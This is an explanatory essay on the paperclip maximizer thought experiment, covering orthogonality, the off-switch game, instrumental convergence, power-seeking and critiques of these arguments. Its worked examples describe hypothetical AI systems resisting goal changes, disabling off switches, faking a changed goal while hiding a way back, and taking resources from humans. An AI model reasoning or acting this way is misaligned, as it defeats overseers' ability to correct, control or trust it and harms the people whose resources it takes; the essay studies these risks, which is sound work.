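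Heylighen anticipates part of this reply, saying that shortcuts like those in chess programs depend on the problem and do not carry over easily to others. Perhaps the only practical way to learn what matters in every area of life is to absorb many values, as he thinks language models do when they learn from human writing. But guidance about what is relevant need not include kindness. A successful con artist, for example, notices a great deal about other people's hopes and fears and uses it to rob them.

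Heylighen disputes that anyone could build an effective paperclip maximizer, or is likely to. His argument does not rule one out in principle, since an ideal agent with unlimited computing power could search through every option.

Dung, however, finds some evidence in reinforcement learning that intelligence does not limit goals. Developers can train a system to do well at almost any reward function, even a silly one. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle with great skill, collecting points instead of playing as intended. But collecting points in a game is a narrow ability, and a system's reward is not automatically its goal. Dung leaves open whether equally varied rewards could produce a system that can solve many kinds of real-world problems. If only certain rewards could do that, intelligence would put some limits on goals.

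### Would such goals survive, and would anyone choose them?

Other critics accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but question whether it would prevail in practice. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, predicts that such goals would lose out in competition. As a machine's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human concept, into its new terms. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this extra work and could pull ahead. The essay doesn't estimate how much work the translation would take, and it could be trivial for a machine able to dismantle planets. The essay also doesn't claim that the winners would care about people.

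Competition also matters only while there are competitors. If one machine became powerful enough to eliminate its rivals, it could keep a foolish goal without being the kind of agent that wins in the long run. The essay calls this possibility "the real crux" and replies that holding on to power would still take a great deal of intelligence. That is plausible, but a paperclip maximizer would have good reason to use its intelligence to stay in power.

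*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives a simpler reason for optimism. Nearly everyone who develops AI wants it to be compatible with human life. If building such a system is not much harder than building any other kind, most advanced systems will probably be compatible too, even though a paperclip maximizer remains possible. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably developers can give a machine the goal they intend, which the orthogonality thesis does not cover.

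## Why is making paperclips a poor final goal?

People make paperclips to hold papers together. Someone with loose papers wants a few, and someone who already has plenty gains nothing from another box. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible ignores that purpose and will keep making them even if there is no paper left to hold. Ebenezer, the miser whom Sparks and Wright describe, treats money in much the same way, as an end rather than a means.

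But people often come to want a means for its own sake without anything going wrong. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may end up loving it and keep running after losing the weight. So the plain answer explains why people don't want endless paperclips, but not what, if anything, is wrong with a machine whose final goal is to make them.

### Poor by what standard?

Instrumentalists can say that making paperclips is a bad goal by human values. According to LessWrong's entry on the paperclip maximizer, it would be stupid for a human to fill the world with paperclips, because that would sacrifice things humans want for their own sake, such as life, love and variety. The machine wants none of these, so by its own standard it loses nothing by sacrificing them. People deciding what to build have no reason to adopt the machine's standard, since they will have to live with the result.

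On the substantive view of rationality, making paperclips is a bad goal without qualification. It would be just as bad if no humans were left to object, or if everyone came to like the idea. Wright and Sparks would call it pointless, and perhaps their best reason would be that there is nothing good about a paperclip nobody will ever use.

The two sides disagree about whether the machine is making a mistake, but they agree that nobody should build it, which is all an engineer needs to know in this case. Their disagreement matters in practice only when people themselves want something bad, or when a machine can change what people want.

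In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun questions whether a world devoted to making paperclips would be as worthless as most people assume. Arun points out that production on a cosmic scale would require science, space travel and a great deal of cooperation, and perhaps even play and art to keep the machines inventive. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet it led to friendship and music. Arun agrees that the outcome would be catastrophic for humanity, so the argument matters only to someone who judges the goal by a wider standard than human survival. Even by that standard the defence is weak, because the machines would keep art only as long as nothing else produced more paperclips. Much of the variety Arun imagines also comes from machines that escape central control and gradually stop making paperclips, so that part of the improvement comes from abandoning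 the goal.

### Paperclips and food

A small calculation shows where the harm comes from. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between paperclips, c, and food, f, and that the value of the result to people is

V = √c + 9√f

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either good adds less utility than the one before. People value both goods, but they value food much more.

At the best split, an extra unit of clips adds as much value as an extra unit of food. The first adds about 1/(2√c) and the second about 9/(2√f), so f = 81c. Since the total is 100 units, clips get about 1.2 and food about 98.8, and the value, √c + 9√f, is about 90.6. If everything goes to clips, the value is √100 = 10.

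In this model, a world with more paperclips is better if nothing else changes. Going from 1.2 units of clips to 100 adds about 8.9 to the world's value but uses up food worth about 89.4. The machine makes this exchange because its utility function gives food a weight of zero.

The next table compares machines that assign different weights to food. Each divides the 100 units to maximize its own utility function, and the last column gives the value of the result to people.

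| What the machine maximizes | Clips | Food | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √c + 9√f | 1.2 | 98.8 | 90.6 |
| √c + 4.5√f | 4.7 | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| √c + √f | 50 | 50 | 70.7 |
| √c + 0.1√f | 99.0 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| √c | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Not every error in a goal is disastrous. A machine whose goal gives food only half the right weight does almost no harm. Writers on AI risk sometimes give the opposite impression. IEET's summary of Bostrom's book quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "getting a goal system 90% right does not give you 90% of the value", just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number doesn't reach somebody 90% like him. His example is an alien species that shares nearly all human values but gets bored much less easily, so it spends most of its computing power replaying one wonderful experience with tiny variations.

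Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on which error the designers make and on how the things people value combine. In the example above, a machine whose goal omitted clips would make only food and still achieve 90. If the value were √c × √f, leaving out either good would reduce it to zero. Human values may be partly like this, since a long life without freedom or company is not obviously worth most of what a full life is worth. Giving both goods positive weight isn't always enough either. A machine that maximized c + 0.5f, without the square roots, would still put all its resources into clips, because a unit of clips would always count for more than a unit of food, however many clips it had already made.

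The harm also depends on how much the machine controls. If it controlled only one of the 100 units and turned it into clips, people could still reach 90.6 by dividing the other 99 as they liked, because they wanted slightly more than one unit of clips anyway. A foolish goal can therefore be harmless in a weak machine, but a paperclip maximizer would usually have reason to acquire more resources.

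### Exactly one million

Setting a limited target may not solve the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips might never stop, since it could never be quite certain that it had made enough. If the goal were exactly one million, he argues, the machine would stop making paperclips but would still have reason to count them.

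Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if there are exactly one million good paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has succeeded. After finishing production, it assigns a 99.9% probability to having succeeded, and another check would raise that to 99.99%. The gain in expected utility is only 0.0009, but the utility function doesn't penalize checking, so the machine checks. The next check might add only 0.00009, which is still a gain. Once it has counted the paperclips often enough, it can inspect them for defects or build more computers to work out what it might have overlooked.

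A penalty of 0.001 for each check would stop this machine, because it stands to gain only 0.0009. But the designers have to choose the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, a machine that was 99% sure would skip a check that would make it 99.9% sure, even if the check took a second. The designers also have to decide what to penalize. If every check carries the same penalty, the machine has reason to make each one enormous, because using every computer on Earth would add nothing to the penalty. A penalty on energy use or on changes to the world would work better, but the designers would then need to say how much each kind of change matters to people, which is the same problem as giving food the right weight.

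In Bostrom's 2012 version, the agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it keeps checking whether it has succeeded only as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. People stop recounting their change for a similar reason, mostly because they have other things to do. A second goal could therefore end the agent's checking, but the agent might pursue that goal without limit instead.

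*Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve. If the machine's only goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight tonight, it has no reason to start building anything that won't be useful until next week. This seems a real improvement, although a very powerful machine could still do a lot of damage before midnight.

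Another suggestion is to let the machine accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom replies that the first such plan it finds might be the one that makes success as likely as possible, regardless of the harm to everyone else. That is possible, but modest plans are usually easier to find than extreme ones, and he doesn't argue that the machine would probably find the extreme one first. The IEET summary expresses uncertainty about how to judge his replies because they rely on so many remote possibilities.

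Understanding an instruction is probably not the main difficulty in getting a machine to follow it. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might know what its makers meant, but it would do what they meant only if that was its goal. Otherwise, the knowledge would just help it predict them. This is a problem for a reading group participant's proposal to tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world in any way. The participant argued that if the machine can understand "make 10 paperclips", it can understand the rest.

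### Bottles, gold and happiness

More than fifty years before Bostrom's paperclip factory, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a bottle factory with a similar fault in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was more worried about machines that learn to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what a country wants, the machine might win on points and lose everything the country cares about, including its survival.

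Wiener's warning applies only to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started them, because the machines act too fast and nobody can undo the results. Before starting such a machine, he wrote, people should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A slow machine with an off switch and an attentive owner doesn't need such an exact purpose. The bottle manufacturer could have stopped the factory at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should.

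Wiener illustrated this with stories about magic that grants wishes literally, such as *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Later writers usually prefer the story of King Midas, which does not appear in Wiener's article. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. His wish, like the paperclip maximizer's utility function, gave no weight to food.

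In Bostrom's "false utopia", people might not notice what is missing, whereas Midas discovered his mistake at his next meal. Suppose people value variety, v, as much as food but forget to say so. Their real values are √c + 9√f + 9√v, but they give the machine only √c + 9√f. The machine achieves 90.6, the highest possible score on that measure, so anyone who uses it to evaluate the result will find nothing wrong. By their real values, the result could have scored 127.7 if almost half of the resources had gone to variety. A false utopia is irreversible, so people could not fix this even if they noticed the loss later.

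*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives useful answers, behaves charmingly and earns money. Once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, because that achieves the goal more fully and reliably.

Here the choice of standard does matter, because after the operation the delighted sponsor might have no complaint. An instrumentalist can condemn the result because it conflicts with the sponsor's earlier preferences, but then needs to explain why those count for more than the present ones. On the substantive view, such a life is poor however the sponsor feels about it.

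### A philanthropic superintelligence

In 2003, Bostrom proposed giving a superintelligence the top goal of "friendliness". He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of its benevolence. He did not worry much about the exact division, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life.

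Bostrom also thought that designers might not have to define the goal in detail. They could ask the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge various outcomes if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. They could also ask it to work out the real intention behind a badly worded request.

The main objection to making friendliness the final goal instead is that it leaves the hardest part undone. Bostrom himself says that how to understand and implement friendliness needs further consideration. A superintelligence could help define friendliness only if it already had the goal of answering honestly and acting on the answer, so its designers would have to get at least that much right without its help. Bostrom's argument that a friendly machine would stay friendly also supports the objection, because a machine that mistook friendliness for giving people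 as much pleasure as possible would have just as much reason to preserve that goal.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticizes Bostrom's view that it is especially difficult to make a superintelligence behave ethically. Part of the difficulty may be smaller than it looks, since a machine that understood people well enough to outwit them all would also have a good idea of what they consider friendly. Its designers would still have to make it act on that idea.

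### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want instead of writing down a detailed goal. If someone told such a machine to make paperclips, it would treat the instruction as evidence that the person wanted some paperclips, not that nothing else mattered.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, 2016) works out when a machine of this kind would let people switch it off. It describes a robot that has a plan and wants whatever is best for the human. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the plan is worth an amount U that the human knows and the robot does not.

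Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 40 and a 30% chance that it is −60. Its options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28

The robot waits because a rational human will stop the plan if it is harmful and allow it if it isn't. If U is the plan's value to the human and switching off has value 0, then waiting has the expected value of the larger of U and 0. This is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off, and it is strictly greater than both if the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad. But a paperclip maximizer learns nothing about the value of paperclips from a human trying to switch it off, so the human is only a threat to production.

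So far the human has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that the human decides wrongly 20% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 28 − 0.2 × 18 = 18.8, still better than acting at once. If the human is wrong more than about 39% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. If the robot were 95% sure that the plan was good, this limit would fall to about 7%, and if it were completely sure, any chance of human error would make ignoring the switch the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

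The main objection to Russell's proposal is that the machine defers only while it has something to learn from the human. As it learns, it becomes more confident and tolerates fewer human errors. If its confidence is justified, people are better off when it corrects their mistakes, but a machine that is confident and wrong is dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the uncertainty must also be well calibrated, meaning that the machine's confidence matches how often it is right. Designers who could guarantee this would have solved much of the original problem. A machine that could find out what people want in some other way might also prefer to disable the switch first and decide what to do after it had learned enough.

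An AI may have reason to disable its off switch even when the human overseeing it is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Suppose a plan is worth 40, but the human lacks a crucial fact and reasonably expects the plan to do harm. An AI that knew the fact but couldn't communicate it would do better for the human by disabling the switch. The AI can always safely defer if the human knows everything relevant, but that condition will be hard to meet when people build an AI to know more than they do.

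In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists further open problems, including how a machine should weigh different people's conflicting preferences and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Wright and Sparks object to relying on preferences at all, because people can want things that are not good, as Russell recognizes. If most people came to want the Earth covered in paperclips, and nobody's other preferences stood in the way, his machine would help them cover it. An instrumentalist would then have to accept that making paperclips was no longer a poor goal by human values, but Wright and Sparks could still call it pointless.

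## What would a paperclip maximizer do, and why?

A paperclip maximizer would spend much of its effort acquiring metal, energy, factories and computers, and making sure that nobody switched it off or gave it another goal, because this would help it make as many paperclips as possible over a long period. A machine that wanted to make staples or calculate the digits of pi would have reason to do most of the same things. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. A harmless-sounding goal could therefore lead to dangerous behaviour, since people also need the metal and energy and are able to switch the machine off.

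### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, four years before Bostrom named the thesis. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals, and acquire resources such as computing power. A machine that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips will protect itself if it predicts fewer paperclips without it, even if it has no fear of death.

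Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and said that they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. Most people file tax returns whatever their ambitions, because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly any ambition, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns.

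Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, and qualifies each of them:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around. But software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy.
- Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later.
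- Self-improvement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, but it takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. A sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.
- Better technology. A more efficient process makes more paperclips from the same steel, unless the process takes more to develop than it will ever save.
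- Resources. Matter and energy are useful for almost anything an agent might want to build or compute.

Bostrom argues that a machine with advanced technology might keep acquiring resources after it had enough to run comfortably, because expanding would take so little. A single spacecraft that could build copies of itself from local materials could start colonizing a large part of the observable universe, so even a small benefit might justify expanding. People often accumulate wealth to impress others. A machine without rivals would lack that motive, but it could have other uses for resources. Even an agent that cared only about what happened on its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defences, or computers to work out how best to arrange the planet. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that lacks the technology, or one whose rivals have already taken everything within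 reach.

The thesis predicts an agent's aims, but not its exact steps. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing against a very strong chess program. A weak player can't predict the program's next move, but can be very confident that the program will win.

### Why it would protect its goal

Suppose engineers want to change a paperclip maximizer so that it wants staples instead. The machine expects 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it accepts the change. It could resist, but it has only a 1% chance of succeeding, and if it fails the engineers will leave no paperclips at all. If its utility is the number of paperclips, the two options have these expected utilities:

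- Accepting: 10
- Resisting: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000

The machine resists, even though it will almost certainly fail. It would do the same for any chance of success above 1 in 100,000.

The machine has to decide whether to accept using its current utility function, which gives staples no value, so it doesn't matter that it might later make five million staples and rate the result very highly. For much the same reason, a parent would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their child and find complete happiness in collecting stamps.

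Now suppose the engineers offer 20,000 paperclips in return for the change. The machine evaluates both options with the same utility function. Accepting is worth 20,010, which is more than 10,000, so it accepts. It would still resist if it thought there was less than about a 50% chance that the engineers would keep their promise.

How much the engineers have to offer depends on the machine's attitude to risk. If its utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, resisting has an expected utility of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, the same as accepting the change and getting 100 paperclips. A machine whose utility is the number of paperclips would accept no fewer than 10,000, though both machines prefer more paperclips to fewer.

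### When it would change its goal

Bostrom gives four kinds of reason an agent might have for changing its own final goal:

- Other agents can see its goals and will treat it better if it changes them. For example, it might make itself value keeping promises so that others will trade with it.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent.
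- Part of its utility function takes a lot of storage or processing and is very unlikely to affect any decision, so it deletes that part.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the first of these through a story about a paperclip maximizer that has reached roughly human-level intelligence and whose programmers are becoming nervous. The machine could promise to look after them, but it realizes that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they probably know this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, expecting this to result in more paperclips than being switched off would. Later it gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity, because people other than the programmers also have reason to fear it.

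Miller and colleagues say that an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. If nobody could tell a real change from a fake one, the machine would do better to act as if its goal had changed while secretly keeping the old one. They add that the machine would prefer to fake the change if it could, or to hide a program that would later switch it back. Its partners know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

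Changing its goal can turn out very badly for a machine by the standard of its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The allies calculate that peace will produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it judged each change worthwhile by the goal it had at the time. It could have made the first change on the condition that it would never accept another that was bad for paperclips, but the thumbtack maximizer might then have trusted it less.

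Miller and colleagues do not conclude that bargaining makes advanced AI safe. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to bargain, so it would probably keep its goal. But they think machines in very intense competition might give up nearly all of their original goals in favour of whatever helped them survive.

### A model of resource use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step an agent chooses an action in each region, and its resources determine which actions are available. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions. It knows exactly what every action will do, and it picks the plan with the highest utility.

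What the agent does in a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where humans live, depends on whether the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that yields new resources and gives back whatever it uses. A solar panel is a rough example because it eventually returns the energy used to make it. They prove that if the agent can use the new resources to do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose in the region.

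They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which has four 0s, and cares nothing about region H, which has four bits of any value. If it left H alone, it would have to burn two bits in A to flip the other two, and would end up with two 1s. By burning everything in H, it can flip all four bits in A. If it also wanted 1s in H, it would set some of H's bits to 1 and burn nearly all the rest. The people living in H might have liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, and neither agent would preserve it.

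The theorems are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They are useful because they make clear what a critic has to deny. In the model, the agent takes resources from both Earth and space unless taking from Earth uses more resources than it yields. This challenges critics who say a superintelligence would leave humanity alone because space has so much more matter and energy. The agent may also trade with people, as other critics expect because trade benefits both sides, but only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking.

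The model leaves out some important things. The agent never makes mistakes or runs out of time to think. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. The model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how they will respond to everything it does. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that a "cheap lunch" exists, meaning a way for the agent to gain more resources than it uses. The theorem doesn't show whether a real machine could gain resources this way by taking the Earth's while people tried to stop it.

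### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from the point that even if an agent would benefit from *having* something, it doesn't follow that the agent should *pursue* it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get such things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

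To avoid such assumptions, Gallow imagines a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent called Sia whose desires are random. We have no reason to expect Sia to prefer any possible world to any other. It is as likely to like a world more than average as to like it less by the same amount, and knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

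The first is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and how much it likes each outcome is drawn at random from the same bell curve. It will choose the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the certain outcomes about 35% of the time. The value of the coin toss is an average of two random numbers, so it is less often extremely high, and therefore less often the highest of the three.

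The second is towards keeping Sia's present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever it now likes better. If it changes them, it will certainly choose a. There are three possible results: a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three, because keeping them makes two of the three results possible.

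The third bias is towards options that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, the chance that today's prize is its favourite is one in ten, so it will usually wait. This bias can favour risking death over staying safe. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Since playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to choose safety.

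Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. An action can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. It is also unclear whether the biases make an attack on humanity more or less likely. An attack might leave a great deal to chance, because the result would depend on how people fought back, and a world without other agents might give Sia fewer choices.

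These results apply more to an unknown AI than to a paperclip maximizer. Sia's random desires can be about any detail of the world, including its own actions, so it is as likely to dislike mining iron as to like it. A paperclip maximizer cares about such details only if they affect the number of paperclips, so it has a reason to mine iron if more iron means more paperclips. Gallow's argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who predicts disaster while knowing nothing about an AI's goals, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's account of the paperclip maximizer.

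### Power

Many writers now group most of these instrumental goals as forms of power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how likely it can make them. Tarsney's agent makes a finite series of choices, maximizes expected utility, and expects its utilities to stay the same. Its utility function is random in a looser sense than Gallow's. We have no reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome over another, we can't rule out any utility function in advance, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. How much it values one outcome may be related to how much it values others.

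Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second would, and more. If the first option extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can do nothing, which usually leads to the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Money and energy fit less well, because saying that they help with every possible goal takes some idealization.

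But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine splitting the rest equally. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally will prefer the first. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the second, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of about 11%.

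Neither kind of power is greater for every agent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. The claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal therefore has some truth, but it may often be of little use for predicting what an AI will do.

The argument becomes more useful if the AI might get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility could do better than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If advanced AIs instead live in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life, the argument may be of little use in predicting their behavior. Several agents can also have absolute power at the same time. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each happily go along with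 anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which would probably be true of a paperclip maximizer and the people around it.

### Would it revise its goal as it learned more?

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) disputes the assumption that a machine's goal is separate from its understanding of the world, starting with what a goal means. As the philosopher Steve Petersen pointed out, a superintelligence told to maximize paperclips would have to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. If it decides the object doesn't count, it will not turn the universe into such objects. A precise technical definition may only postpone the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be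 wrong. An engineer today who received instructions mentioning phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning, would have to decide what the instructions were supposed to mean.

Totschnig also questions whether the machine would accept the goal at all. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, and would therefore know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would look for values that it could recognize as valid, and might then drop the goal its makers gave it. Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, and so is the hope that a superintelligence would stay under human control.

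The same goal can lead to unexpected behaviour depending on what the machine takes "paperclip" to mean, but this doesn't show that it would choose a kinder interpretation. If its concept of a paperclip was simply a metal shape, it could learn everything about offices and still count clips that nobody could use. If it decided instead that a paperclip must be usable, it might make enormous quantities of paper for the clips to hold.

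The argument about validity assumes that an agent that understands justification will demand it of its own goal. Totschnig would say that it will, but as Häggström said of Müller and Cannon's Go machine, a machine that can question its goal need not give it up. The assumption may be true of some minds, but anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will deny that it must be true of all minds, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them. Even if Totschnig is right, the machine might do a great deal of damage before it reconsidered, and its new goal might be as bad for people as the old one.

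The computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees that an AI might change its goal, but for more ordinary reasons. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) points out that the usual argument assumes a perfect reasoner. No machine can model reality perfectly, because the model would have to be as complex as reality itself, so a machine that would never knowingly change its utility function could still change it by accident. Practical systems also have limited time and memory, so they may settle for a good enough action rather than the best one, and might even change their goals deliberately as a result. This is a strong objection to the claim that a machine's goal can never change. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that the machine has a reason to prevent changes, and a machine that knew it was prone to such accidents would have a reason to guard against them.

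Dennis also suggests that a fixed final goal can allow very flexible behaviour. A machine that ultimately aimed to serve humanity could adopt the goal of making paperclips, notice when there were enough, and switch to making something else. To an observer, it would appear to revise its goals, although its final goal never changed.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that means-end rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational in this sense if it has a goal and fails to take a required means to it. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so failing to pursue it isn't irrational in this sense. For example, someone who plans to run a marathon and doesn't train may be irrational, but someone who stops training after giving up the plan isn't irrational for that reason.

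Southan and colleagues distinguish this means-rationality from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Someone who drops a worthwhile goal for no reason may be making a mistake about ends. But supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis rely only on means-rationality, so they can't use that mistake to explain why a machine would keep its goal.

The objection fits the view that instrumental irrationality is a kind of incoherence. Kant's poisoner could become coherent by giving up his goal, so if rationality requires only coherence, it is not irrational to drop a goal.

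In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter replied that this seemed to be a debate over words. The machines worth fearing are those that want something in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and it doesn't matter whether anyone calls that a "goal". Another reply, which appears with the authors' post about the paper, is more precise. An AI may judge all future states by the values it has now, and preferences of this kind protect themselves. In symbols, it maximizes

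E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and E is expected value. V₀ is the AI's *present* way of valuing states, which it applies to all future times, including those when it might value things differently.

The paperclip maximizer is an agent of this kind. Its utility depends on how many paperclips exist, even if it later stops wanting them. When the engineers offer to change its goal, it judges the predictable results of accepting by the goal it still has. In the worked example, accepting would mean choosing 10 paperclips over an expected 10,000. The machine wouldn't object to the change afterwards, but that doesn't affect the utility it assigns to accepting now.

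The timing problem is more serious for agents whose goals can lapse, as people's often do, without the agent using the old goal to decide whether to drop it. Such an agent might have no tendency to keep its goal, and losing interest wouldn't violate means-end rationality. Southan and colleagues therefore seem to be right that means-end rationality alone doesn't imply goal preservation, which follows instead from a particular way of valuing the future that an AI might not have.

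### From paperclips to disaster

Even a machine with all five of Bostrom's instrumental goals would not necessarily endanger anyone. The disaster in the paperclip story also requires the following:

- A long-range goal. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk. A paperclip maximizer cares about the distant future, so it can afford to spend years preparing.
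- Great power. The machine must be able to get and use resources on a scale that harms people. Wanting the Earth's iron is not enough.
- No effective opposition. If people or other machines can stop it, the machine has reason to bargain, obey or wait. Bostrom draws his most extreme conclusions about what he calls a "singleton", a superintelligence with no significant rivals.

Tarsney adds that the machine's makers must have failed to remove its tendency to seek power before they used it, and is unsure whether preventing this will be hard. Sharadin (2024) is more sceptical of the whole argument, which relies on the idea that certain actions "promote" an agent's goals. Sharadin considers two accounts of what promoting a goal involves and concludes that the argument gives people no reason to be scared on either one.

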